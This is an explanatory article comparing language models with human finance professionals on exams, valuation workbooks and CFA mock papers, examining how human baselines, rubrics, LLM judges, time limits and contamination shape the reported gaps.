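# Language models and human financial experts: knowledge tests, judgement tasks and use in finance

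## How a language model is compared with a financial expert

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and can write, summarise, answer questions and follow instructions. Over the past few years, researchers have given language models and finance professionals the same exam questions, company reports and valuation exercises, and compared the results. The results matter to banks and funds because they have to decide whether a model that scores well on a test can take over part of an analyst's work. Some are already moving in that direction. DBS, a bank in Singapore, has begun to build controls for AI systems into the preparation of credit memos, the documents in which bank staff assess a borrower, according to *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, a June 2026 article in The Asian Banker.

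How much a test score should count in such a decision depends largely on how the researchers produced it.

### The systems and the work

By itself, a language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in several steps with tools such as search, code or spreadsheets. For example, it might look up a company's filings, run calculations on them and save the result as a workbook. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, puts more weight on autonomy. The glossary of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agentic systems as carrying out long tasks and often making decisions with limited human oversight. A language model alone can take an exam, but comparing it with professionals at work usually requires an agent, because professionals mostly deliver documents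 and spreadsheets.

Financial analysts study companies' accounts, forecast trends and write reports with recommendations, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts* page, which counts about 443,100 such jobs in 2025. Many also build valuation workbooks, which project a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow several years ahead and use the projections to calculate a value per share. Accountants prepare and check financial statements; *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives the example of a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. Personal financial advisers help individuals manage their money and plan ahead.

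### Questions with one right answer, and questions with several

A knowledge test is a set of questions that each have one correct answer, fixed in advance, so marking it takes no expertise. A typical question concerns duration, a measure of how strongly a bond's price reacts to interest rates. When a bond's yield rises, its price falls by about its modified duration times the rise in yield. If a bond has a modified duration of 7 and its yield rises by half a percentage point, the correct answer is that its price falls by about 7 × 0.5 = 3.5%.

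A subjective task has more than one defensible answer, and someone must judge the quality of the work. One example is deciding whether a company is overvalued. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth C / (r − g), where C is next year's cash flow per share, r is the discount rate (the yearly return that investors demand for the risk) and g is the rate at which the cash flow grows forever. Take a company without debt, with C = $5 and g = 3%. An analyst who chooses a discount rate of 8% values the share at $100, while a colleague who chooses 9.47% values it at about $77. If the shares trade at $90, the first analyst will call them cheap and the second will call them overvalued, though both did the arithmetic correctly. The difference of 1.47 percentage points is realistic. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the median difference between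 the discount rates of professionals who had valued the same company.

### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest way to compare a model with an expert is to give both the same questions and count the correct answers. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put questions from users of Chinese and US investment platforms to 21 models and two financial experts. Across nine tasks, the experts averaged 84.8% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 61.5%. The experts' score is the human baseline, which is the score people get on the same task under stated conditions. The gap is the human baseline minus the model's score. It is 23.3 points here, and would be negative if the model scored higher.

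Such tests are easy to repeat, and when the correct answer is settled, there is little dispute over the results. They are good evidence of whether a model can do a well-defined piece of reasoning, but weaker evidence of whether it can do a job in which the analyst must first work out which question matters and which figures bear on it. An accuracy figure also does not show whether the model states less confidence in the answers it gets wrong.

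In the second design, the model and the human expert each produce a piece of work, and graders score both. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used this design for 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation read a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work produced for it. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

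This comparison is much closer to what an employer pays for, but a grader can still reward a report that reads well and recommends the wrong share. The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that some models had recognisable styles and that xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Their tasks gave the full context in the prompt and allowed a single attempt with no discussion. They left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, which makes up a fair part of an analyst's week.

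The third design checks the experts' and models' forecasts against what happened. One of the nine tasks in BizFinBench.v2 was to predict a share's closing price to within 1%. The experts succeeded 32.3% of the time and GPT-5 32.1%. This kind of scoring doesn't depend on a grader's judgement. But markets are noisy, so researchers need many forecasts to tell skill from luck. They must also use events later than the model's training data, or they will be testing its memory.

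Outcome comparisons can also rest on very little evidence about the experts. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model portfolios with two professional investors. One of them, the fund manager Bill Miller, is represented only by the record of an exchange-traded fund that his firm runs. The paper attributes the professionals' better returns to independent, forward-looking reasoning. A fund's returns cannot establish that such reasoning produced them, and a comparison with two investors over one trading period cannot rule out luck.

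All of these designs compare a model working alone with a person working alone. Many firms instead want decision support, in which a person makes the decision and is responsible for it, and the model's output is one input. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that tests of the model alone measure something different from tests of the person and model together. They cite earlier work in which tuning a model for the highest accuracy on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found the more complex model's behaviour hard to predict. A bank that wants its analysts to check a model's drafts therefore cannot infer the quality of the checked drafts from the model's score when tested alone.

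### How graders turn work into a number

Graders of subjective tasks often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring the work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the criteria should be explicit and separate enough for different graders to check each one independently. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a rubric for financial research in which the score is the points for the criteria that the work passes, divided by the total points available.

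Changing the weights in a rubric can change the score of the same answer. Lee and colleagues describe a rubric for a question about the company QVC that asked for two leverage ratios, which measure how heavily a company relies on debt. The first draft gave 25 of the 100 points to each ratio and 25 to the twelve-month figure in the denominator. After a review, each ratio carried 30 points and the denominator 15. An answer that stated both ratios correctly but met no other criterion would have scored 50 under the draft and 60 under the final rubric.

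Expert grading is slow. A single comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average, and graders in *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) spent more than two and a half hours on each valuation workbook. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' or people's work. Researchers usually check a grader by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how closely two graders' scores of the same work match. In GDPval, the human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Three LLM judges in *Joules-to-GDP* agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons, but models that agree may still share a mistake that an expert would catch.

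Krumdick and colleagues found that their LLM judge gave models' workbooks higher marks than human experts did, even with a detailed rubric. Although the rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, a study that used such a judge for the models and human graders for the people would understate the gap between them.

### Choices that move the gap

The choice of people to compare with a language model probably matters most. Lu and colleagues had 55 people and 24 AI agents build complete valuation workbooks from the same material, and scored the workbooks by the same rules. In these July 2026 tests, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4 out of 100. Twelve senior analysts averaged 88.3, 18 junior analysts 66.0 and 25 finance students 43.2. The best agent was therefore 34.9 points behind the senior analysts but 10.2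 points ahead of the students.

Studies use the word "expert" loosely. Guo, Xia and colleagues (2023) used PhD students in finance as experts on the academic questions in *FinEval*, a Chinese test of financial knowledge, and three undergraduates to represent ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a study of general ability, but a bank would learn little from it about its own analysts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) advises researchers to publish each person's answers because averages can hide large differences between people.

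Time limits are harder to equalise. Lu and colleagues stopped each agent after 30 minutes, while the people had no time limit and took a median of 200 to 273 minutes, depending on the group. In FrontierFinance, the professionals took an average of 18.3 hours per workbook and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took just under one. If the professionals were also limited to an hour, most would not finish the workbook and the result would be reversed. Neither rule is clearly fairer. Employers who care about quality will want a comparison without a time limit, while those who care about cost will want to know what each side can do for the same money.

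*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and models the same instructions, response format and external tools, and Lu and colleagues accordingly denied both sides internet access. Even then, the result depends on how much effort the researchers put into setting up the model. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, largely by telling it to check its own work more carefully. Krumdick and colleagues deliberately kept their set-up simple, so their agents may have had room to improve. The number of runs also matters because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

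The choice of questions can change the result of a comparison between people and models. FinEval compared them on 260 multiple-choice questions that it describes as relatively easy, and easy questions tend to narrow the gap because both sides get most of them right. The type of task also matters. In FrontierFinance, experts graded ten workbooks from each side. On the two that modelled a merger, the professionals and GPT-5.4 both averaged 75.25%. On the two discounted-cash-flow valuations, which estimate a company's worth from its future cash flows, the professionals led by 12.2 points. Two tasks of each type are far too few for firm conclusions about mergers or valuations, but they show that a different mix of tasks would have changed the overall result.

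A model's training data may also contain the test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores because the model can repeat an answer without working it out. FinEval drew many of its academic questions from publicly accessible mock exams, so contamination is a real possibility. It used only human participants who had not seen the questions, but it is much harder to establish that a model has not seen them when its developer does not publish the training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that firms that rely on test scores to show regulatory compliance should have to disclose whether anyone has checked the test for contamination.

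### Distance from a perfect score and distance from an expert

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score models, have no human baseline. Readers who see that a model scored 60% then tend to assume that a competent professional would have scored close to 100%. When researchers have tested professionals, the professionals have often not scored that high. The table compares the two distances in points out of 100.

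| Task | Model | Model's score | Experts' score | Distance from perfect | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calculation (Guo and colleagues, BizFinBench.v2) | GPT-5 | 89.2 | 100 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Judging user sentiment (same study) | GPT-5 | 18.8 | 57.9 | 81.2 | 39.1 |
| Predicting share prices (same study) | GPT-5 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 67.9 | 0.2 |
| Building financial workbooks (Krumdick and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 29.1 | 6.3 |
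| Building valuation workbooks (Lu and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 88.3 (seniors) | 46.6 | 34.9 |

For calculation, a model's distance from a perfect score is the same as its distance from the experts, because the experts made no errors. For share prices, the two distances are almost unrelated. A score of 32.1% is low, but the professionals did no better, which suggests that the task is close to impossible at that precision. The 77.2% in FrontierFinance is harder to interpret. Some of the missing points will be real mistakes, and others may be reasonable choices that differ from the rubric writer's.

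Missing human baselines are also common outside finance. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that report human performance and explain how it was measured. When a baseline is too expensive or impractical, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to explain the omission and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or experts' views on what a given score would mean. A bank can use earlier models' scores to see whether a new model has improved, but not to see how it would compare with the bank's own analysts.

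## Multiple-choice knowledge: FinEval and XFinBench

Two finance knowledge tests, FinEval and XFinBench, have human baselines, and experts scored higher than the best model on both. But both comparisons used models from 2024, and newer models score much higher on similar questions.

### People and models in FinEval

FinEval consists of 8,351 questions in Chinese. Of these, 4,661 cover academic subjects such as economics and accounting, and 1,640 cover security. Both parts are mostly multiple-choice, with four options per question. Guo and colleagues drew on these two parts for the 260 questions they used to compare people with models. The three undergraduates had no earlier exposure to finance or security. The finance PhD students answered only the academic questions, and security specialists with more than five years of experience answered the security questions.

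| Who answered | Academic | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 35.1 | 26.0 | 30.1 |
| Experts | 84.9 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 78.1 | 76.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average of the six models in the comparison. Its gap to the experts was 9.2 points overall, 13.4 on the academic questions and 5.0 on security. The students' average is given as 30.1, but the simple mean of their two scores is 30.6. The other averages are simple means, so the students' figure either uses a different weighting or is an error.

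Guessing at random among four options gives 25% correct answers on average. The students scored 26.0 on security, which is about what guessing would produce, and 35.1 on the academic questions, which is not far above it. The comparison shows only that the models know more about finance than people who have never studied it, although Guo and colleagues conclude that models have surpassed ordinary people in the field.

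The expert baseline is also a poor measure of professional skill in finance. Half of the average comes from questions about computer security. One asks which practice to avoid when protecting sensitive user data, and the answer is storing login details in an unencrypted database. Few financial analysts need to know this. The academic score is more relevant and is a fair baseline for academic knowledge, but it comes from PhD students, who may well know textbook finance better than a working analyst does.

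### Whether both sides answered the same questions

To save money, Guo and colleagues tested the models on 20% of the dataset. For the contest they used about 20% of the academic and security questions in that smaller set, choosing relatively easy ones. In both subjects, all six models' contest scores match their scores in the paper's main results to the decimal. It is very unlikely that every model scored exactly the same on 260 easier questions as on the full evaluation set of roughly 1,260. The researchers probably gave the easier questions to the people and copied the models' scores from the main results. If so, the contest overstates the experts' lead by an unknown amount.

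Even if both sides did answer the same 260 questions, chance would blur the result, because another 260 questions would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a share p of correct answers to n questions, its square is p(1 − p)/n, and for the difference between two independent scores the squares add up. With the experts at 0.859 and GPT-4o at 0.767, the standard error of the gap is

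√(0.859 × 0.141 / 260 + 0.767 × 0.233 / 260) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 2.5 to 16 points. The experts' lead is probably more than luck in the choice of questions, but it could be a quarter of the reported size or nearly twice as large.

The evidence for a gap on security is much weaker. If the 260 questions had the same mix as the full dataset, about 192 were academic and 68 were on security. The standard error of the gap is then about 4.2 points for the academic questions and 6.2 for security. The academic gap of 13.4 points is still clear, but the security gap of 5.0 points is smaller than its standard error. Guo and colleagues say that GPT-4o came very close to the experts on security, but the figures are equally consistent with no gap.

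These calculations treat the models' and the PhD students' answers as independent. If both answered the same questions and tended to miss the same ones, the true standard error is a little smaller. But the calculations also ignore differences between people, and another group of PhD students might have scored several points higher or lower. If the models answered all 1,260 questions, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, but the extra questions would not correct for one side having had an easier test.

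### FinEval's open-ended questions

The other 2,050 questions in FinEval are closer to what analysts do, but they have no human baseline. They comprise 1,434 questions on industry work, such as investment research and advice, and 616 agent tasks, in which the model must plan steps, remember earlier information or use software tools. Guo and colleagues left them out of the human comparison partly because ordinary people might find them too difficult. The 85.9 therefore does not measure how well experts would have done on them.

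The researchers scored answers to the industry questions with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between, and divides its length by the length of each text. The score combines the two fractions. If the reference is "The shares look overvalued at 90 dollars", the answer "The shares look undervalued at 90 dollars" matches six of its seven words and scores 86%, although it reaches the opposite conclusion. The correct answer "At 90 dollars they are too expensive" scores 43%.

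The results suggest that this measure hardly separates good models from weaker ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 61.2 on the industry questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.6, although Claude was almost 12 points ahead on the academic questions. GPT-4o came first with 61.3. It had drafted the reference answers, which financial experts then reviewed, so it may have scored higher because those answers resembled its own wording. The scores are so close that it is hard to tell whether this happened.

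GPT-4o also judged the agent tasks, again using reference answers that it had drafted and experts had reviewed. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79.3 and itself 73.9, which is weak evidence against favouritism. This does not show that its scores are accurate, because LLM judges and human experts often disagree about the same work.

Guo and colleagues then sorted a sample of wrong answers from ten models into three types. In logical reasoning errors, the model misused a formula, miscalculated or drew a conclusion that did not follow. In contextual misunderstandings, it missed relevant information or failed to connect distant parts of a text. In the third type, weak handling of ambiguity, it misread a vague request, made something up or brought in tools and data that the task did not need. This type made up 41.1% of errors for closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, and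 29.4% for open ones.

The paper concludes from this that closed models are more prone to problems with ambiguity, but shares of errors don't show that. A model with 29 ambiguity errors out of 100 handles vague requests worse than a model with 25 out of 60, even though ambiguity accounts for a smaller share of its errors (29% against about 42%). The stronger models may have made fewer errors of the other two types. The finding still matters for interpreting multiple-choice scores, because analysts often have to work out what a client wants from a vague request, and a question with four fixed options tests almost none of that skill.

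### XFinBench's timed experts

*XFinBench* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) documents its human baseline much better. Its 4,235 questions come from exercises in three graduate-level textbooks, on corporate finance, derivatives, and money and banking. GPT-4o turned the exercises into questions with one clear answer, and a checking stage removed about a third of these questions. The final set contains true-or-false statements, multiple-choice questions and calculations.

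Three people with master's degrees in finance each answered the same 1,000 questions, drawn at random from the XFinBench test set. They could use standard calculators, but not financial calculators or books. They had five minutes for each statement or multiple-choice question and ten for each calculation. All three had taken courses covering the textbooks, and none had helped to build the test. Because the sample was random, their questions should have been about as hard as the models'. There is no such assurance for FinEval.

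The people scored 79.8% overall. The best model, an early version of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024, scored 67.3%, a gap of 12.5 points.

Much of this gap depends on how strictly Zhang and colleagues marked the calculations. One question concerns a share that will pay $1.50 in one year and a final $45 in two years. Investors require a return of 15%, and the solver must find the equal payment in each of the two years that would have the same value today. The share's two payments are worth 1.50/1.15 + 45/1.15² = $35.33 today. A payment of $1 in each year is worth 1/1.15 + 1/1.15² = $1.6257, so the answer is 35.33/1.6257 = $21.73. A solver who rounds 1.6257 to 1.63 gets $21.67, which is wrong under exact matching but right under a rule that accepts answers within 0.5%.

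On calculations without a table, o1 scored 34.2% under exact matching and 62.0% with the 0.5% tolerance, while the people scored 63.8% and 77.6%. The tolerance therefore cuts the gap from 29.6 points to 15.6. The paper's overall scores, which show a gap of 12.5 points, are consistent with exact matching. Recombining the published scores for each question type with the tolerance puts o1 at about 78% and the people at about 86%, a gap of 7 to 8 points. Which rule is better depends on the use. An accountant closing the books needs the exact figure, but an error of a quarter of a percent rarely matters in a valuation that rests on an estimated discount rate.

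Zhang and colleagues also divided the questions by the capability they require. The scores for calculations here use the 0.5% tolerance.

| Capability | People | o1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding terminology | 91.0 | 88.9 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning about time, such as cash flows in different years | 79.5 | 59.1 | 20.4 |
| Forecasting from economic theory | 86.2 | 74.7 | 11.5 |
| Planning for different scenarios | 75.8 | 60.1 | 15.7 |
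| Numerical modelling of a company's finances | 78.0 | 66.5 | 11.5 |

The question format explains part of the gap between o1's results on financial terminology and its results on reasoning. About three quarters of the terminology questions are true-or-false, where guessing earns 50%, while calculations make up about 90% or more of the questions on time, scenarios and modelling. Comparing time with modelling is more informative, because both consist almost entirely of calculations, and o1 was much further behind on time. The forecasting figure is the least certain, since the people probably answered only about 50 such questions. The researchers did not test o1 on questions with images.

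On multiple-choice questions without images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (94.2%) and o1 (94.0%) scored higher than the people tested (92.1%). On questions with a chart or diagram, the people scored 81.1% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 65.3%. GPT-4o misread where a curve lay or where two curves crossed in 35 of 100 sampled answers to these questions.

### What newer models score

Developers have since replaced all of these models. No one appears to have repeated either comparison with humans using current models, but several tests from 2026 show how much models have improved.

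The most direct evidence comes from *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o alongside newer models. It gave 17 models 10,198 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for two professional qualifications, in investment analysis and in financial risk management. GPT-4o scored 69.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17, scored 85.3%. This 16.1-point gap is larger than the experts' lead over GPT-4o in FinEval (9.2 points) and about the same as their lead in XFinBench (16.2 points under exact matching). If the same improvement carried over to those tests, current models would be ahead of the human experts in FinEval and about level with them in XFinBench.

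*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, May 2026) compared models on different kinds of financial questions and found that a model that does well on one kind does not always do well on another. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, scored 85.7% on established tests about company reports but only 56.5% on the new exam-type questions. The difference was small for the strongest models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus had the best exam-type score, 87.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 87.6%.

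FINESSE-Bench has 3,993 questions, including sets at three levels of difficulty modelled on a professional exam. Every model compared across the levels did worse at the third than at the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 89.8% to 82.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 79.6% to 57.9%. Some of the fall could come from length, since third-level questions average almost 4,000 characters, more than ten times as long as first-level ones. But the second-level questions are nearly as long, and Claude did slightly better on those than on the first level.

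There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. Stanishevskii and colleagues collected the questions from public websites and teaching material without fully recording where each came from, and they accept that some may be in the models' training data. There is also no human baseline. Oddly, GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% on the exam-type questions, 12 points below the older GPT-5.2. The settings may explain this better than a loss of knowledge would.

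FinExam-10K has no human baseline either, and 2,573 of its questions are missing the table, chart or case description that they refer to. The paper classes a question as hard when most of the models get it wrong, and most of the hard questions are incomplete in this way. The best score on the 372 hard questions with complete information was 54.6%, but low scores on hard questions are largely a result of how the paper defines them.

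The models tended to make the same mistakes. On a typical hard question with complete information, 92% of the wrong answers fell on the same option, compared with about 61% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. All 17 models missed the same 47 questions with complete information. A few of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which would produce the same pattern, although Lin and colleagues had four people with finance qualifications review the material. If most are real errors by the models, a bank that uses one model to check another will often get the same wrong answer twice.

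### Fresh exam papers and their human candidates

Contamination is less of a concern when the questions are newer than the models' training data. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) used 321 questions from six Japanese finance exams held between May and August 2026, after every training cut-off date that the developers had reported. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. The protection is good but incomplete, because some developers report no cut-off date and a company may continue training a model after the date it gives.

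Sugiura and colleagues did not test any people, but one of the six exams is the first stage of Japan's national accounting qualification, and candidates took the same paper in May 2026. According to the Financial Services Agency's official summary of results, *試験結果の概要（令和８年公認会計士試験第Ⅱ回短答式試験）* (2026), 11,102 candidates handed in answers and their average score was 44.3%. The pass mark was 70%, and 995 candidates passed. Claude Fable 5 scored 97.1%, about 53 points above the average candidate. Only eight candidates scored 95% or more, according to the agency's table of scores.

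The average covers all candidates, most of whom failed, so it is not an expert baseline. Candidates who passed are a better reference, and Claude scored higher than nearly all of them too. The two scales may also differ slightly, because the official score is a share of total marks and JFinBench counts every question equally. That difference could hardly explain a lead this large.

The models did worst on the licensing exam for tax accountants, which consists of essays and long calculations. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4% and GPT-6 Astra 73.7%. An LLM judge marked the essays by counting how many key points of a reference answer they covered. The reference answers came from a preparatory school, not from the examiners, so the models may have lost some marks for not matching the school's view of a good answer.

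Sugiura and colleagues found that most failures across all 12 models came from missing knowledge and that errors of arithmetic alone were rare. Models often stated the purpose of a legal provision correctly but failed to list its requirements. This weakness differs from the rounding errors that lost o1 so many marks in XFinBench, and it is easier to remedy because the provision can be looked up, as a practising tax accountant would do. Every model improved when the researchers gave it web access and a terminal for calculations, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.3% overall. The agents whose browsing the researchers examined went most often to the Japanese government's database of statutes.

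Supplying a model with financial formulas does not always improve its accuracy. Lin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 formulas that a search system retrieved for each question. The model corrected 505 wrong answers but missed 538 questions that it had answered correctly without the formulas. In a separate set-up with GPT-4o, an LLM judge found no relevant formula for 68.7% of the questions. Supplying three formulas anyway lowered accuracy on those questions by 1.1 points.

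## The Chartered Financial Analyst exams

The CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, runs the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, a professional qualification with exams at three levels. Researchers have tested language models on these exams since 2023, when GPT-4 passed mock versions of the first level and was borderline on the second. By December 2025 six newer models had passed mock versions of all three levels. No one appears to have given people and models the same CFA exam paper, so any comparison with humans has to rely on pass marks and pass rates.

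### The three levels and the people who take them

Level I tests basic knowledge with 180 separate multiple-choice questions, each with three options. In one sample question, candidates identify an assumption of technical analysis, the attempt to predict prices from past prices. Level II has 88 multiple-choice questions in groups of four. Each group follows a case description, usually with tables, and candidates have to find the relevant facts and apply what they know. In one sample, they read about a wealth manager's new client and then calculate the cash flow per share of a property trust. Level II requires much more reading. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions in the institute's mock exams average 146 characters at Level I and 2,148 at Level II.

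Level III combines multiple-choice questions with written answers, again based on cases. In a results announcement from the CFA Institute (2026), interim president Tricia Rothschild said candidates must "demonstrate and justify sound portfolio decisions based on investor objectives". For example, a candidate might have to recommend a mix of assets for a family with a stated income need and explain the choice.

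According to an earlier announcement from the CFA Institute (2025), candidates who pass the exams also need 4,000 hours of relevant work experience and at least two references to earn the charter. They must complete a set of practical modules and confirm every year that they will follow a code of ethics.

Most candidates fail the first two levels, and about half fail the third. The figures below come from the CFA Institute's *CFA Program candidate exam results* (2026) and, for the August exam, from the Free Press Journal's *CFA Level III Results 2026 Out At cfainstitute.org* (2026).

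| Level | Exam | Candidates | Passed | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | May 2026 | 31,566 | 39% | 41% |
| II | May 2026 | 18,111 | 43% | 46% |
| III | August 2026 | 13,940 | 47% | 49% |

In August, 56% of first-time Level III candidates passed. All Level III candidates had already passed the other two levels, so the exam is hard even for a selected group. But the pass rate doesn't show candidates' scores, so it cannot serve as a human baseline or be used to calculate a gap in points.

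The institute also keeps its pass marks secret. A panel of charterholders judges how hard the questions are, and the mark varies from one exam to the next. Researchers therefore have to guess the mark to say whether a model "passed".

### GPT-4 in 2023

The first such guess came from Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, a study by J.P. Morgan's AI research group and two universities. The institute does not release past papers, so the researchers used five mock exams for Level I and two for Level II. They left out Level III because experts would have had to grade the written answers. For the pass marks they turned to candidates' estimates on Reddit and a careers website, and settled on these rules:

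- Level I: at least 70% overall and 60% in every topic.
- Level II: at least 60% overall and 50% in every topic.

GPT-4 passed Level I, scoring between 73.2% and 74.6% depending on the prompt. On Level II it scored 57.4% when it answered directly and 61.4% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Callanan and colleagues called the direct result "unclear" and the step-by-step result a pass. By their own rule, though, the direct result was a fail, because GPT-4 also scored below 50% in ethics, economics and portfolio management. Later papers often shorten these findings to "GPT-4 failed Level II", which is true only of the direct answers.

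Neither Level II result is strong evidence of whether GPT-4 would have passed. With 176 questions, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 3.7 points, and both scores are within that distance of the assumed pass mark. The assumed mark could easily be wrong by more than that.

In a 2024 study by Mahfouz and colleagues that used similar rules, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus passed the first two levels. GPT-4o scored only 46.2% on the written part of Level III, so that level still looked like a barrier.

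### Essays at Level III

*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on Level III alone, using 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions worth 149 points. The questions came from AnalystPrep, a company that prepares candidates for the exam. Three of the six authors work for GoodFin, a company that helped to fund the study.

The ten leading general-purpose models' best scores ranged from 71.7% to 76.7% on the multiple-choice questions and from 63.1% to 83.2% on the essays. Shetty and colleagues conclude that strong models now perform similarly on simpler tasks but differ on those that need synthesis and a written argument. That is plausible, but the multiple-choice test may also have been too short to separate the models. It had only 60 questions, so their best scores correspond to between 43 and 46 right answers, and each score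 has a standard error of more than five percentage points.

The averages by type of model give the conclusion better support. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, beat the others by 3.7 points on multiple choice and by about 12 on essays. A human grader found an advantage of about 13 points on the essays.

In the set-up that the researchers examined most closely, each model wrote three answers to every essay question, rated them from 0 to 10 and submitted the one it rated highest. GPT-4.1 then graded the submitted answers using the case, a reference answer and a scoring guide. One certified expert with experience of Level III graded the same 989 answers. The expert and GPT-4.1 gave the same mark to about 70% of them, but the expert's marks were higher by 5.6 points out of 100 on average.

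| Model | Essay score from GPT-4.1 | Essay score from the human |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.2 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 38.9 |

OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first when the LLM judge did the grading, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first when the human did. The leading models passed under both graders, but weaker ones could fail under the LLM judge and pass under the human. The researchers took 65% as the pass mark. If GPT-4.1 had scored 69.4% on the multiple-choice questions, the average for models without special reasoning ability, then averaging that with its essay score would give 61.9% under the LLM judge and 69.0% under the human.

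GPT-4.1 probably did not favour its own work, since it marked its own essays 14.1 points lower than the human grader did, the largest difference for any of the 23 models. The researchers suspect that their prompt made GPT-4.1 too harsh, because they told it to be strict and gave it reference answers that were shorter than most of the models' essays. In FrontierFinance, by contrast, the LLM judge marked valuation workbooks more generously than the experts did. Only one human graded the essays, though, and another certified expert might have been stricter.

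### All three levels in December 2025

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave nine models 980 mock questions: 540 for Level I, 176 for Level II and 264 for Level III. Half of the Level III questions were multiple-choice and half were written. The Level I and II questions came from the institute's own practice material, and the Level III questions came from AnalystPrep. The researchers kept the 2023 rules for Levels I and II. For Level III they required an average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written parts, a figure they took from an exam-preparation website.

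All six reasoning models passed every level. The table gives each model's better score from two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. It also includes GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 | 93.2 | 81.8 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
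| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro's 97.6% is a Level I score in the paper's results table and conclusion, but the abstract misprints it as Level II. GPT-4o also passed all three levels, although its Level III average with direct answers was 63.2%, just above the assumed pass mark.

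The written scores are the least certain because an LLM judge, o4-mini, marked all of them and no human checked its marks. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while its multiple-choice scores fell slightly. Patel and colleagues warn that the judge may have given answers higher marks just for being longer.

Comparison with the 2024 study gives another reason for caution. GPT-4o's written score was 20.5 points higher in the new study, which the researchers attribute to different mock exams and a newer version of the model. But the much older ChatGPT gained more, 27 points, on the written part, and both models gained only 5 to 8 points on multiple choice. Easier written questions or more lenient grading would explain this pattern better than an improvement in the models.

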